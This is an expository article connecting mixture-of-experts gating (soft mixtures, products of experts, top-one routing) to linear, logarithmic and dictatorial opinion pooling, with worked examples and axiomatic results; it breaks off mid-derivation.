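# Mixture, product and top-one gating as linear, logarithmic and dictatorial opinion pooling

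## Gates, experts and opinion pools

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model made up of several component models, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert counts for a given input. Opinion pooling, a problem in statistics and philosophy, is the task of combining several people's probabilities for the same events into one set of probabilities. Much of the mathematics of the two subjects is the same. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives a linear opinion pool, and multiplying them gives a logarithmic pool or a close relative of it. Sending each input to a single expert gives what pooling theorists call a dictatorship, except that the dictator changes with the input.

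The match is useful because pooling theorists have worked out in detail which properties each rule has, and their results apply to a machine-learning system wherever the match is exact.

### Experts, gates and log loss

An expert here is a component model that gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each input. The input might be a photograph and the outcomes its possible labels, or the input might be text and the outcomes the possible next words. The probability that expert $i$ gives to outcome $o$ on input $c$ is $p_i(o \mid c)$. In the pooling literature the experts are people. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine three climate scientists who put the chance of a given temperature rise at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The plain average of these is 0.5. They define a pooling function as any function that takes the individual probability distributions and returns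 a single collective one.

A neural network usually produces its distribution in two steps. The last layer gives each outcome a real number $z_o$, the logit, which can be negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total:

$$p(o) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{z_{o'}}}$$

The results are all positive and sum to one. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the results, so each logit is a log-probability plus an unknown constant shared by all the logits.

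Gates commonly use softmax too, with one score per expert instead of one per outcome. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, an early description of such a system, Jacobs and Jordan choose softmax because they require the gate's outputs to be nonnegative and sum to one. The resulting weight $g_i(c)$ depends on the input, so an expert can dominate on one input and have almost no influence on another.

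Log loss scores a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 3.22 for 0.04, and zero for 1. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that modern networks train almost exclusively on cross-entropy, which is the average log loss.

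The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much log loss a wrong forecast adds. If outcomes really follow $q$ and the forecaster uses $p$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_o q(o) \log \frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

is the expected extra loss compared with forecasting $q$ itself. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided: swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the value, and the difference between averaging and multiplying turns out to rest on that.

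### Three rules and where they come from

The oldest of the three rules is the weighted average. Dietrich and List trace it to the statistician Mervyn Stone, "or even Laplace". Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, gave each member of a group a weight and asked when a decision based on the pooled distribution does at least as well as the worst of the decisions the members would have made alone. Even this modest guarantee needed proof: one of his theorems covers groups of two and restricts the probabilities, and another restricts the available decisions and the utilities instead. By the time Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the field, it had grown enough to need a taxonomy of solutions and an extensive annotated bibliography. With weights that a gate supplies, the rule reads

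$$p(o \mid c) = \sum_i g_i(c)\, p_i(o \mid c), \qquad g_i(c) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i g_i(c) = 1.$$

For any one input, a mixture of experts is a linear pool. Its gate changes the weights from input to input, whereas Dietrich and List define linear pooling with fixed weights.

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues arrived at the same formula in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991) while trying to train networks to divide a task among themselves. Earlier systems, including one by Jacobs, had blended the experts' output vectors and compared the blend with the target. Each expert then learned to cancel the error left by the others, and many experts ended up contributing to each case. The 1991 design instead selects one expert at random to produce the whole answer, using the gate's weights as the selection probabilities. The training error is the negative log probability of the target under the resulting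 mixture.

Averaging distributions differs from averaging answers. Hinton, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, asks in his lecture *Mixtures of Experts* how many times the earth rotates on its axis in a year. Someone who knows that the earth's orbit around the sun adds or removes one turn, but not which, should put probability on both 364.25 and 366.25. Averaging the two answers gives 365.25, which neither possibility allows.

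Jacobs and colleagues tested their design on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Each expert gave a distribution over the four classes. The system averaged these distributions using the gate's proportions as weights, which is linear pooling, and chose the most probable class. Mixtures of four and of eight experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, as did ordinary networks of similar size, but the mixtures reached the training criterion in about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for the ordinary networks. Jacobs later wrote *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, a review that covers the linear opinion pool and methods in which a decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and updates a prior on them.

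The multiplying rule entered machine learning as a complaint about mixtures. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, observed that a mixture's posterior distribution cannot be sharper than the individual models in it. His example is images of faces, which take about 35 numbers to describe (shape, pose, expression, lighting). Each expert in a mixture has to be broad to help cover that space, so the mixture stays broad. If the experts multiply their probabilities instead, each can constrain a few dimensions and the product constrains them all. For sentences, one expert might check that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number. In general form:

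$$p(o \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)} \prod_i p_i(o \mid c)^{w_i(c)}$$

where $Z(c)$ is the sum of the products over all outcomes, so that the result sums to one.

The exponents determine the type of pool. When they are nonnegative and sum to one, the formula is a rescaled weighted geometric average, which pooling theorists call a logarithmic (or geometric) pool. When every exponent is one, it is Hinton's plain product, which they call simple multiplicative pooling. The term "product of experts" is used loosely. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the geometric average and cites Hinton, whose exponents are all one. Dietrich and List distinguish the geometric and multiplicative rules and argue that the choice between them depends on whether the experts rely on shared or private information.

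Top-one routing drops the combination altogether:

$$p(o \mid c) = p_{k(c)}(o \mid c), \qquad k(c) = \arg\max_i g_i(c).$$

Dietrich and List describe a linear pool with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0 as an "expert rule" or dictatorship. Their dictator is the same individual every time; here the gate picks one per input, which makes the rule an input-dependent dictatorship. Soft gates can drift towards it without anyone imposing it. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that after training the gate nearly always gave a weight near 1 to one expert on each case. The random switch of the 1991 design is something else again, a random dictatorship: it draws one expert by weight and uses that expert's answer. Over many draws the outcomes occur with the linear pool's probabilities, which is why Lee and colleagues treat the two as equivalent.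 (The expert layers inside large language models mostly combine hidden vectors rather than probabilities, and the match with pooling is looser there.)

### One example with three outcomes

Take three outcomes x, y and z, two experts with nearly opposite opinions, and equal weights.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Expert B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Linear pool | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
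| Logarithmic pool | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Plain product | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Top-one routing | 0.64 or 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 or 0.64 |

The linear pool averages each column, so x gets (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, z gets the same by symmetry, and y stays at 0.32. For the logarithmic pool, the square roots of the products are 0.16, 0.32 and 0.16. Dividing by their sum, 0.64, gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The plain product skips the square root, so it divides 0.0256, 0.1024 and 0.0256 by their sum, 0.1536. Top-one routing returns A's row or B's row unchanged. With exactly equal weights the scores tie, and the tie-breaking method determines which row it returns.

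Neither expert ranks outcome y first, but both give it a moderate 0.32. Multiplying their probabilities puts y clearly first, while averaging them puts it narrowly last. Slightly different experts would put y first under both rules. With (0.60, 0.36, 0.04) and its mirror image, the linear pool gives y 0.36 and the other outcomes 0.32 each. The rules treat disagreement differently whatever the exact figures. A's 0.64 for x makes up for B's 0.04 in an average, but in a product B's 0.04 pulls x down however high A's probability is. Razafindralambo and colleagues describe mixtures as a logical "OR" and products as a logical "AND".

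One can sample from the linear pool by choosing an expert with a coin toss and drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution. For the plain product, Hinton describes a slower procedure, which draws an outcome independently from every expert and repeats until all the outcomes match. With A and B, the outcomes would match on about 15% of attempts, and two thirds of those matches would be y.

The logarithmic pool is the softmax of the experts' average log-probabilities. The averages are (−0.446 − 3.219)/2 = −1.833 for x, −1.139 for y and −1.833 for z, and their softmax is 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Averaging the experts' raw logits gives the same result, because each expert's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by an added constant, which softmax ignores.

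### Each average as a best compromise

Both averages in the example are real compromises between the experts, because each minimizes a weighted average KL divergence to them. They differ only in the direction of the divergence. Razafindralambo and colleagues credit both results to Amari (2007), and Lee and colleagues use the same two results to derive both pools from one principle.

The linear pool is the distribution $p$ that minimizes $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p)$. The proof takes one line of algebra. Call the linear pool $p_{\text{lin}}$ and split the logarithm at it:

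$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_{\text{lin}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{lin}} \,\|\, p).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$, and the second reaches its minimum of zero when $p = p_{\text{lin}}$. So if one expert is exactly right, and that expert is $i$ with probability $w_i$, the linear pool is the forecast with the lowest expected log loss.

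The logarithmic pool minimizes the reverse quantity, $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i)$. With $p_{\log}$ for the pool and $Z$ for its rescaling constant,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\log}) - \log Z,$$

and again only the KL term depends on $p$. Here outcomes follow the compromise $p$, and the quantity to keep small is the average extra loss that the experts would suffer by forecasting with their own distributions.

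For experts A and B, with natural logarithms, the costs come out as follows.

| Candidate for $p$ | Average $\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p)$ | Average $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | **0.319** | 0.513 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.385 | **0.446** |
| Plain product | 0.569 | 0.503 |
| Expert A alone | 0.832 | 0.832 |

The linear and logarithmic pools each score best in the column for their own criterion. The plain product is best in neither column because it puts more probability on y than is optimal under either criterion. Adopting a single expert is the worst choice in both.

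The direction of the divergence also explains why the linear pool acts like an OR and the logarithmic pool like an AND. $\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p)$ is infinite if $p$ gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under expert $i$, so the linear pool has to cover every outcome that any expert with positive weight allows. $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_i)$ is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under expert $i$, so a single zero acts as a veto in the logarithmic pool. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so experts that use it can strongly penalize an outcome but not veto it.

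None of this is a reason to prefer one of the two directions over the other. The table below matches each gate to its pool, and later sections qualify each match.

| Gate | What it computes | Opinion pool |
|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture | Weighted average of the experts' probabilities | Linear pool |
| Product, exponents summing to one | Weighted geometric average, rescaled | Logarithmic pool |
| Product, every exponent one | Product of the probabilities, rescaled | Plain product (simple multiplicative pooling) |
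| Top-one routing | The top-scoring expert's distribution, unchanged | Input-dependent dictatorship |

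## What can be asked of a pooling rule

There are infinitely many possible pooling rules, so pooling theorists rarely compare them one by one. They write down requirements, called axioms, that a good rule should meet, and prove which rules meet them. Dietrich and List point out that one family of rules may meet the axioms, or several families, or none. All three outcomes occur with the axioms below.

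Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the experts' distributions over a finite list of outcomes for one input, and let $F(p_1, \dots, p_n)$ be the pooled distribution. An event is any set of outcomes, such as "x or z", and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

### Agreement among the experts

Unanimity preservation requires that if all the experts give the same distribution, the pool returns it:

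$$F(p, \dots, p) = p \quad \text{for every distribution } p.$$

The linear pool passes because the average of identical numbers is that number. The logarithmic pool passes because its exponents sum to one, so $p^{w_1 + \dots + w_n} = p$. The plain product fails. If both experts in the running example gave A's distribution, (0.64, 0.32, 0.04), the product would be about (0.80, 0.20, 0.00). The probability of x would rise from 0.64 to 0.80 even though neither expert had new information. Anyone able to add copies of an expert could push the probability of its most likely outcome as close to 1 as they liked.

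*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) distinguishes agreement about everything from agreement about a single event. The stronger requirement is that the pool keep the experts' probability for any event they agree on, even if they disagree about the rest. The linear pool meets this requirement, but the logarithmic pool does not. For example, experts A and B both give y a probability of 0.32, but their logarithmic pool gives it 0.50.

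Even the weaker version is questionable if the experts hold different private evidence. Dietrich and List imagine a climate panel whose members each started with a much lower probability for an event, saw separate evidence for it, and now put 0.9 on it. Their combined evidence supports more than 0.9. Dietrich makes the same point about a group whose members all put 70% on a hypothesis. If they have identical information, the group has good reason to adopt 70%, but if their information differs, the right figure may be much higher or lower. So the product's 0.80 would be reasonable for two experts who reached A's distribution from unrelated evidence, but it is a mistake for two copies of one expert.

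### One event at a time

Eventwise independence requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Formally, for every event $E$ there is a function $D_E$ such that

$$F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(E) = D_E\big(p_1(E), \dots, p_n(E)\big).$$

Marginalization is about the list of outcomes instead. Let $m$ be an operation that merges some outcomes into one and adds up their probabilities. The requirement is that merging and pooling can happen in either order:

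$$F\big(m(p_1), \dots, m(p_n)\big) = m\big(F(p_1, \dots, p_n)\big).$$

McConway proved in 1981 that the two requirements are equivalent. If we merge all outcomes into two, $E$ and not-$E$, the experts' reports contain only their probabilities for $E$. So if merging makes no difference, the pooled probability of $E$ can depend only on those probabilities. Conversely, if the pooled probability of $E$ depends only on the experts' probabilities for $E$, merging makes no difference, because the merged reports still contain those probabilities.

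In the running example, grouping x and z together changes the logarithmic pool's probability for y but not the linear pool's. If the experts report only on whether the outcome will be y, both give 0.32 to y and 0.68 to not-y, and both pools return 0.32 for y. If the experts report on x, y and z separately, the linear pool still gives y 0.32, but the logarithmic pool gives it 0.50.

This happens because of the rescaling. Before rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives y a weight of 0.32 in both cases. It gives not-y a weight of $\sqrt{0.68 \times 0.68} = 0.68$ if the experts report it as one event, but only 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 if they report x and z separately. Splitting an event can never raise its weight, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for two equally weighted experts and by Hölder's inequality in general. It lowers the weight whenever the experts disagree about the proportions inside the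 event, as A and B do almost completely.

So whoever writes the list of outcomes can lower the probability that a logarithmic pool gives an event, by splitting the event into parts whose relative likelihood the experts disagree about. The effect is often small. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give no rain a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling the three-way forecasts raises the probability of no rain from 0.50 to about 0.515. With A and B the shift is large because their disagreement is extreme.

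Dietrich and List give two further arguments for eventwise independence. The democratic argument is that a group's view on an issue should come from its members' views on that issue. The practical argument is that a panel can settle events one at a time, without returning to earlier ones.

### Why only averages pass

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with more than two outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. The original papers used a slightly different unanimity condition, that the pool assigns an event probability zero if every expert does. The result is surprising because eventwise independence seems to allow a different and arbitrarily complicated function for every event.

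The proof needs only three outcomes, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The functions $D_x$, $D_y$ and $D_z$ pool the experts' probabilities for each outcome, and $u$, $v$ and so on are lists of probabilities, one per expert.

1. If every expert gives the same distribution and it has a zero for some outcome, unanimity preservation forces the pool to give that outcome zero. So each function returns 0 when all its inputs are 0.
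2. Let the experts give x the probabilities $u$, y the probabilities $v$, and z whatever remains. The pooled probabilities must sum to one, so $D_x(u) + D_y(v) + D_z(1-u-v) = 1$.
3. Now move all of y's probability to x. This gives $D_x(u+v) + D_z(1-u-v) = 1$. Comparing the two equations, $D_x(u) + D_y(v) = D_x(u+v)$.
4. Setting $u$ to zero shows that $D_y$ and $D_x$ are the same function. Call it $D$. Then $D(u) + D(v) = D(u+v)$, and the only functions with this property that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums, $D(u) = \sum_i w_i u_i$, with no negative weights.
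5. Unanimity preservation makes the weights sum to one.

The argument needs a third outcome, so it stops at step 2 when there are only two. In that case even the logarithmic pool is eventwise independent, because an expert's probability for rain also determines their probability for no rain.

Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, showed that if a rule need not preserve unanimity, marginalization also allows it to mix in a fixed distribution $Q$ that does not depend on the experts, and to use some negative weights. For example, the rule could put 80% on the experts' average and 20% on $Q$.

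The theorem also rules out giving an expert more weight on the outcomes it predicts best, which a designer might well want to do. Suppose a rule used A's probability for x, B's for z, and their average for y. The results would be 0.64, 0.64 and 0.32, which add up to 1.6. Rescaling them would restore a proper distribution but violate eventwise independence. A gate can still favour different experts on different inputs, because each input is a separate pooling problem, but on any one input a linear pool must use the same weights for every outcome.

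The main objection to eventwise independence concerns composite events. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, give the example of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". It would be odd to pool its probability while ignoring what the experts think about blizzards and about interest rates. "Not y" is also a composite event. A and B both give it probability 0.68, but A puts most of that on x and B puts most of it on z. Under eventwise independence, the pooled probability of "not y" cannot depend on this disagreement.

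One response is to apply the requirement only where it is plausible. In a companion paper, Dietrich and List (2013) propose pooling the basic events first and letting the results constrain the derivative ones. This helps a committee whose basic events are a blizzard and a rate increase, which can both happen, but not a classifier, whose basic events are single outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. The proof above used only single outcomes, so a rule that preserves unanimity and pools x, y and z separately, using only the probabilities assigned to each, must still be linear.

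### Evidence before pooling or after it

External Bayesianity requires that it make no difference whether shared evidence arrives before or after pooling. Represent the evidence by a likelihood function $L$, which gives each outcome the probability that the evidence would appear if that outcome were the true one. Updating a distribution $p$ on it gives

$$p^L(o) = \frac{p(o)\,L(o)}{\sum_{o'} p(o')\,L(o')},$$

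and the axiom reads

$$F(p_1^L, \dots, p_n^L) = F(p_1, \dots, p_n)^L.$$

Madansky introduced external Bayesianity in *Externally Bayesian Groups* (RAND, 1964). He started from the axiom that a rational group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian.

Suppose A and B learn that z is false. If they pool linearly first, they get (0.34, 0.32, 0.34), and removing z raises the probability of x to 0.34/0.66 = 17/33, or 0.515. If they update first, A's probability for x becomes 2/3 and B's becomes 1/9, and the average is 7/18, or 0.389. So x is more probable than y only if they pool first. The logarithmic pool gives x a probability of 1/3 in both orders. The table also shows the plain product and a dictatorship by A.

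| | y, from full reports | y, from "y or not y" | x, pooled and then updated | x, updated and then pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.515 | 0.389 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Plain product | 0.667 | 0.181 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Expert A alone | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Anyone who controls the timing of the news can therefore choose which option the linear pool favours. An advocate of x would release the news after the experts had pooled, while an advocate of y would release it before. According to Faria and Smith's *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (1997), Raiffa illustrated the problem in 1968 with people who try to gain influence by insisting that the group pool their opinions before the result of an experiment is known. Dietrich and List note that someone who does this may only want to improve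 the group's opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew add a legal case, in which a company's board is liable for a harm if it considered that harm likely enough. If the board's probability depends on whether it pools or updates first, its liability may too. An externally Bayesian group also saves some work, because its members need not meet again when new data arrive.

The plain product passes the test in the table, but only because the evidence ruled out an outcome entirely. If the evidence is instead twice as likely under x as under y or z, pooling before updating gives x a probability of 2/7, while updating first gives it 4/9, because the product then counts the same evidence once for each expert. Elkin and Pettigrew define external Bayesianity only for evidence that the experts learn with certainty, and every multiplicative rule satisfies that definition. Dietrich and List's definition, used here,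 covers graded evidence and excludes the plain product. When the experts share the evidence, the stricter definition is better, since counting one observation twice is an error whether or not it is conclusive.

Dietrich and List defend the axiom only for shared evidence. If each expert instead receives a private item of evidence, and these items happen to have the same likelihood function, the group should take all $n$ items into account rather than treat them as one.

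One can also object to the fixed weights, even if the evidence is shared. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday. Daniel thinks it very likely and Fang very unlikely. They then read that she did win. Daniel made the better forecast, so it seems natural to give him more weight from now on, but external Bayesianity requires the same rule, with the same weights, before and after the news. Faria and Smith report a similar complaint by Lindley, who found it perverse that a group must fix its weights in advance.

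A theorem of Raiffa's shows that if a group pools linearly both before and after the evidence, and updates correctly in between, each expert's new weight must be proportional to the old weight times the probability that the expert gave to the evidence. A gave "not z" 0.96 and B gave it 0.36, so A's weight rises from 1/2 to 0.96/1.32 = 8/11. With the new weights, the average of the updated opinions is 8/11 × 2/3 + 3/11 × 1/9 = 17/33, the same result as pooling first and then updating. A gate that revises its weights this way is a Bayesian gate. The linear pool therefore fails because its weights are fixed, which is a less serious fault than the flip from x to y first suggests.

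### What singles out the logarithmic pool

The proof that the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian takes one line. Updating multiplies each expert's distribution by $L$ and rescales, so up to a constant

$$\prod_i (p_i L)^{w_i} = L^{w_1 + \dots + w_n} \prod_i p_i^{w_i} = L \prod_i p_i^{w_i}.$$

Everything depends on the exponents summing to one. In the plain product they sum to $n$, and $L$ appears $n$ times.

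In a logarithmic pool, the odds between two outcomes are the weighted geometric average of the experts' odds between those two. If A thinks x is twice as likely as y and B thinks it is one eighth as likely, the geometric average of 2 and 1/8 is 1/2, which is the pool's ratio of 0.25 to 0.50. The calculation doesn't use outcome z, so removing z leaves this ratio unchanged. Similarly, the linear pool computes the probability of each event from the experts' probabilities for that event alone. *Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling* (1984) derives the logarithmic pool from a single axiom, "Relative Propensity Consistency".

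It is harder to prove that only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved it "under certain regularity conditions", and those conditions do a lot of work. The central one, as Faria and Smith state it, is that before rescaling the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on that outcome and on the experts' probabilities for it:

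$$F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(o) \propto P\big(o, p_1(o), \dots, p_n(o)\big).$$

Genest also assumed that the outcomes form a continuum and that $P$ is the same function at every outcome. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, dropped these two assumptions. They required only that the outcomes can be split into at least four parts of non-zero size, which already excludes a list as short as x, y and z. The externally Bayesian rules are then those of the form

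$$F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(o) \propto g(o) \prod_i p_i(o)^{w_i},$$

where $g$ is a fixed positive function and the weights sum to one but may be negative.

Labels and words are discrete, so this wider family is the relevant one for most machine-learning systems. Unanimity preservation rules out $g$, which would otherwise multiply the distribution that identical experts share, but it still allows negative weights. With weights of 2 for A and −1 for B, the pool gives x a probability of about 0.97, far above either expert's, because B's low probability for x now raises the pooled one. That rule preserves unanimity and is externally Bayesian, so the ordinary logarithmic pool requires a separate condition ruling out negative weights.

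Dropping the central condition as well allows still more rules. Dietrich and List explain that the weights may then depend on the experts' opinions, provided that they stay the same whenever shared evidence can turn one set of opinions into another. Faria and Smith call the central condition "a strong and rather arbitrary requirement", and Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling still lacks a fully compelling characterization. The argument that the linear pool is the only rule of its kind is cleaner, but it rests on an axiom that many people would reject.

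Wagner (2010) showed that external Bayesianity covers more kinds of evidence than its definition suggests. Evidence sometimes shifts the probabilities of some events without making any of them certain, and updating on such evidence is called Jeffrey conditioning. For discrete distributions, a pooling method is externally Bayesian exactly when pooling before or after Jeffrey conditioning gives the same result, provided the evidence is described by ratios of new to old odds rather than by the new probabilities.

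With more than two outcomes, the only unanimity-preserving rules that satisfy both marginalization and external Bayesianity are dictatorships by one fixed expert. Merging outcomes shows how the two requirements conflict. The news that z is false has the same likelihood for both experts on x, y and z, namely 1, 1 and 0. Suppose x and z are merged into "not y". A thinks that "not y" is nearly always x, so A gives the news a probability of 0.94 if y is false, while B gives it 0.06. External Bayesianity no longer applies, because the experts no longer share a likelihood. The forum post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* uses this point to answer a critic, Mennen, who had counted the logarithmic pool's sensitivity to merging against it. The post argues that the fault lies with merging, because Bayesian updating is not well defined for merged outcomes. That explains the sensitivity, but the person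 who chooses the list of outcomes can still exploit it.

### Judgments of independence

Independence preservation has caused more argument than the other requirements. It requires that if every expert regards two events as probabilistically independent, so that learning one would not change the probability of the other, they are also independent under the pooled distribution.

The linear pool can fail badly to preserve independence. Suppose one forecaster gives probability 0.9 to rain tomorrow and 0.9 to a rise in share prices, another gives 0.1 to each, and both regard the events as independent. Averaging their forecasts gives each event probability 0.5 but gives both together (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.25. Conditioning on rain would then raise the pooled probability of a rise in share prices from 0.5 to 0.82. This increase has some justification, because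 rain is evidence that the first forecaster is the better one.

The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations, so it keeps the events independent. Faria and Smith prefer externally Bayesian pools partly because they tend to preserve this kind of structured independence. But independence is no longer guaranteed if the outcomes are divided more finely. Suppose two other forecasters give 0.25 to each combination, then divide "rain and a rise" into heavy and light rain, one as 0.20 and 0.05 and the other as 0.05 and 0.20. The logarithmic pool now gives a rise in share prices a probability of 0.474 overall, but 0.444 if it rains. Dietrich and List report that non-dictatorial linear, geometric and multiplicative pools all fail to preserve independence in general. Genest's paper on marginalization shows that a rule satisfying both marginalization and independence preservation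 must return either one expert's opinion or a fixed distribution that gives every event probability 0 or 1 regardless of the experts.

Elkin and Pettigrew take the failure seriously, citing an argument by Kyburg and Pittarelli that a group whose pool breaks the requirement will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Dietrich and List doubt that the requirement is reasonable. Two events can be independent in everyone's opinion by numerical accident, without reflecting any insight into causes, and they see no reason for a group to preserve that kind of independence. They would preserve only the independencies that come from the causal structure of the situation.

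## Soft mixture gating as linear pooling

Under linear pooling, updating the experts before pooling gives the same result as updating the pool afterwards only if the gate weights are also updated by Bayes' rule. The original mixture of experts used this formula for its weights, but only in training.

### The mixture of 1991

On input $c$, the system that Jacobs and colleagues built gives outcome $o$ the probability

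$$P(o \mid c) = \sum_i g_i(c)\, p_i(o \mid c).$$

This is the formula for a linear pool, provided the gate's weights depend only on the input. If the gate gave extra weight to more confident experts, the weights would depend on the experts' opinions, and the rule would no longer be linear.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers experts that each return the same number whatever the input. A fixed-weight average of these experts is also a constant, but softmax weights that depend on the input let it approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough experts. At any given input, the pooled opinion still stays within the range of the experts' opinions. Experts A and B both give y a probability of 0.32, so any mixture of the two also gives y 0.32.

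In training, each input comes with its correct answer $o^*$, and gradient descent adjusts the experts and the gate to raise $\log P(o^* \mid c)$. Two derivatives describe what happens. Let $s_i$ be the gate's score for expert $i$ before the softmax. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log P(o^* \mid c)}{\partial \log p_i(o^* \mid c)} = h_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \log P(o^* \mid c)}{\partial s_i} = h_i - g_i(c), \qquad h_i = \frac{g_i(c)\, p_i(o^* \mid c)}{\sum_j g_j(c)\, p_j(o^* \mid c)}.$$

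The responsibility $h_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the credit for the correct answer. Each expert learns from a case in proportion to its responsibility. Training raises the gate's score for an expert when the expert's responsibility exceeds its weight, which happens when the expert gave the correct answer a higher probability than the pool did.

Suppose the weights are equal and the correct answer is x. A's responsibility is 0.64/0.68 = 16/17, or about 0.94, and B's is 1/17. Nearly all of the correction goes to A, and the gate shifts weight towards A on inputs like this one. If the correct answer is y, each expert has a responsibility of 1/2 and the gate's weights do not change.

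This makes experts specialize, because an expert that does slightly better on some group of cases gets more weight there, so it learns more from those cases and does better still. In the vowel experiment, the four vowels formed two overlapping pairs. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise boundary, the best one for a single expert handling every case. They separated once one of them happened to receive more error from one pair. In the run that Jacobs and colleagues plotted, one expert learned to distinguish the vowels of the first pair, while two others shared the second pair and together traced its slightly curved boundary. Each run used four or eight experts, and all but two or three finished with weights of practically zero.

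Nowlan and Hinton found that the gate's input affects how the experts divide the work. When their gate also received the speaker's identity, the experts roughly split the speakers into men, women and children. One expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

Jacobs and colleagues also tried a simpler training error, the expected squared distance between the target and the answer of one expert drawn at random by weight. This worked, but the mixture's log probability worked better. Their experts were Gaussian, so the squared distance is an expert's log loss up to constants. The simpler error is therefore the weighted average of the experts' separate log losses, while the error that worked better is the log loss of their linear pool.

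The difference matters most early in training. Suppose two experts have equal weights and miss the target by distances of 2 and 3. The simpler error gives corrections in the ratio 2 to 3, so the worse expert moves faster. The mixture error gives responsibilities of 0.92 and 0.08, so the better expert moves about eight times as fast as the other.

### One expert is right, but which?

The formula can be interpreted as a model in which exactly one expert describes how the answer arises in each case, and that expert's index $K$ is unobserved. The gate gives $P(K = i \mid c) = g_i(c)$, expert $i$ gives $P(o \mid c, K = i) = p_i(o \mid c)$, and summing over $K$ produces the linear pool.

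Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, treat averaging as correct only when the uncertainty is about which reading, passage, expert or model applies. If two sources give 0.3 and 0.8 for the two possible readings of an ambiguous question, and the readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.55. If the same numbers come from independent evidence about a single question, with a shared prior of 1/2, the correct probability is 0.63.

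Dietrich and List hold that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not on epistemic grounds, because averaging may fail to use the information behind the opinions. This view needs qualifying when exactly one expert applies to each case and the weights are the true probabilities of each expert applying. Averaging then loses none of that information and gives the correct probability. In a committee of people, nothing ensures that exactly one member is right. Training a mixture comes close to ensuring it, because it fits the experts and the gate together so that the one-expert-per-case assumption describes the data as well as possible.

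The same interpretation explains why a random dictatorship gives answers with the linear pool's probabilities. The probability of drawing expert $i$ from the gate and then $o$ from that expert is $g_i(c)\,p_i(o \mid c)$, and summing over the experts gives the pool. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot distinguish a sampled gate from a linear pool.

This equivalence applies to answers drawn one at a time. A system that draws an expert and reports that expert's whole distribution is a different forecaster. If the outcome is x, the linear pool's log loss is 1.08, while reporting A's or B's distribution at random gives an expected log loss of 1.83. Because the logarithm is concave, the pool's loss never exceeds that expected loss.

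### How the weights have to move

Let $P = \sum_i w_i P_i$ be a linear pool, and suppose everyone learns that an event $E$ has occurred. Conditioning the pool on $E$ gives

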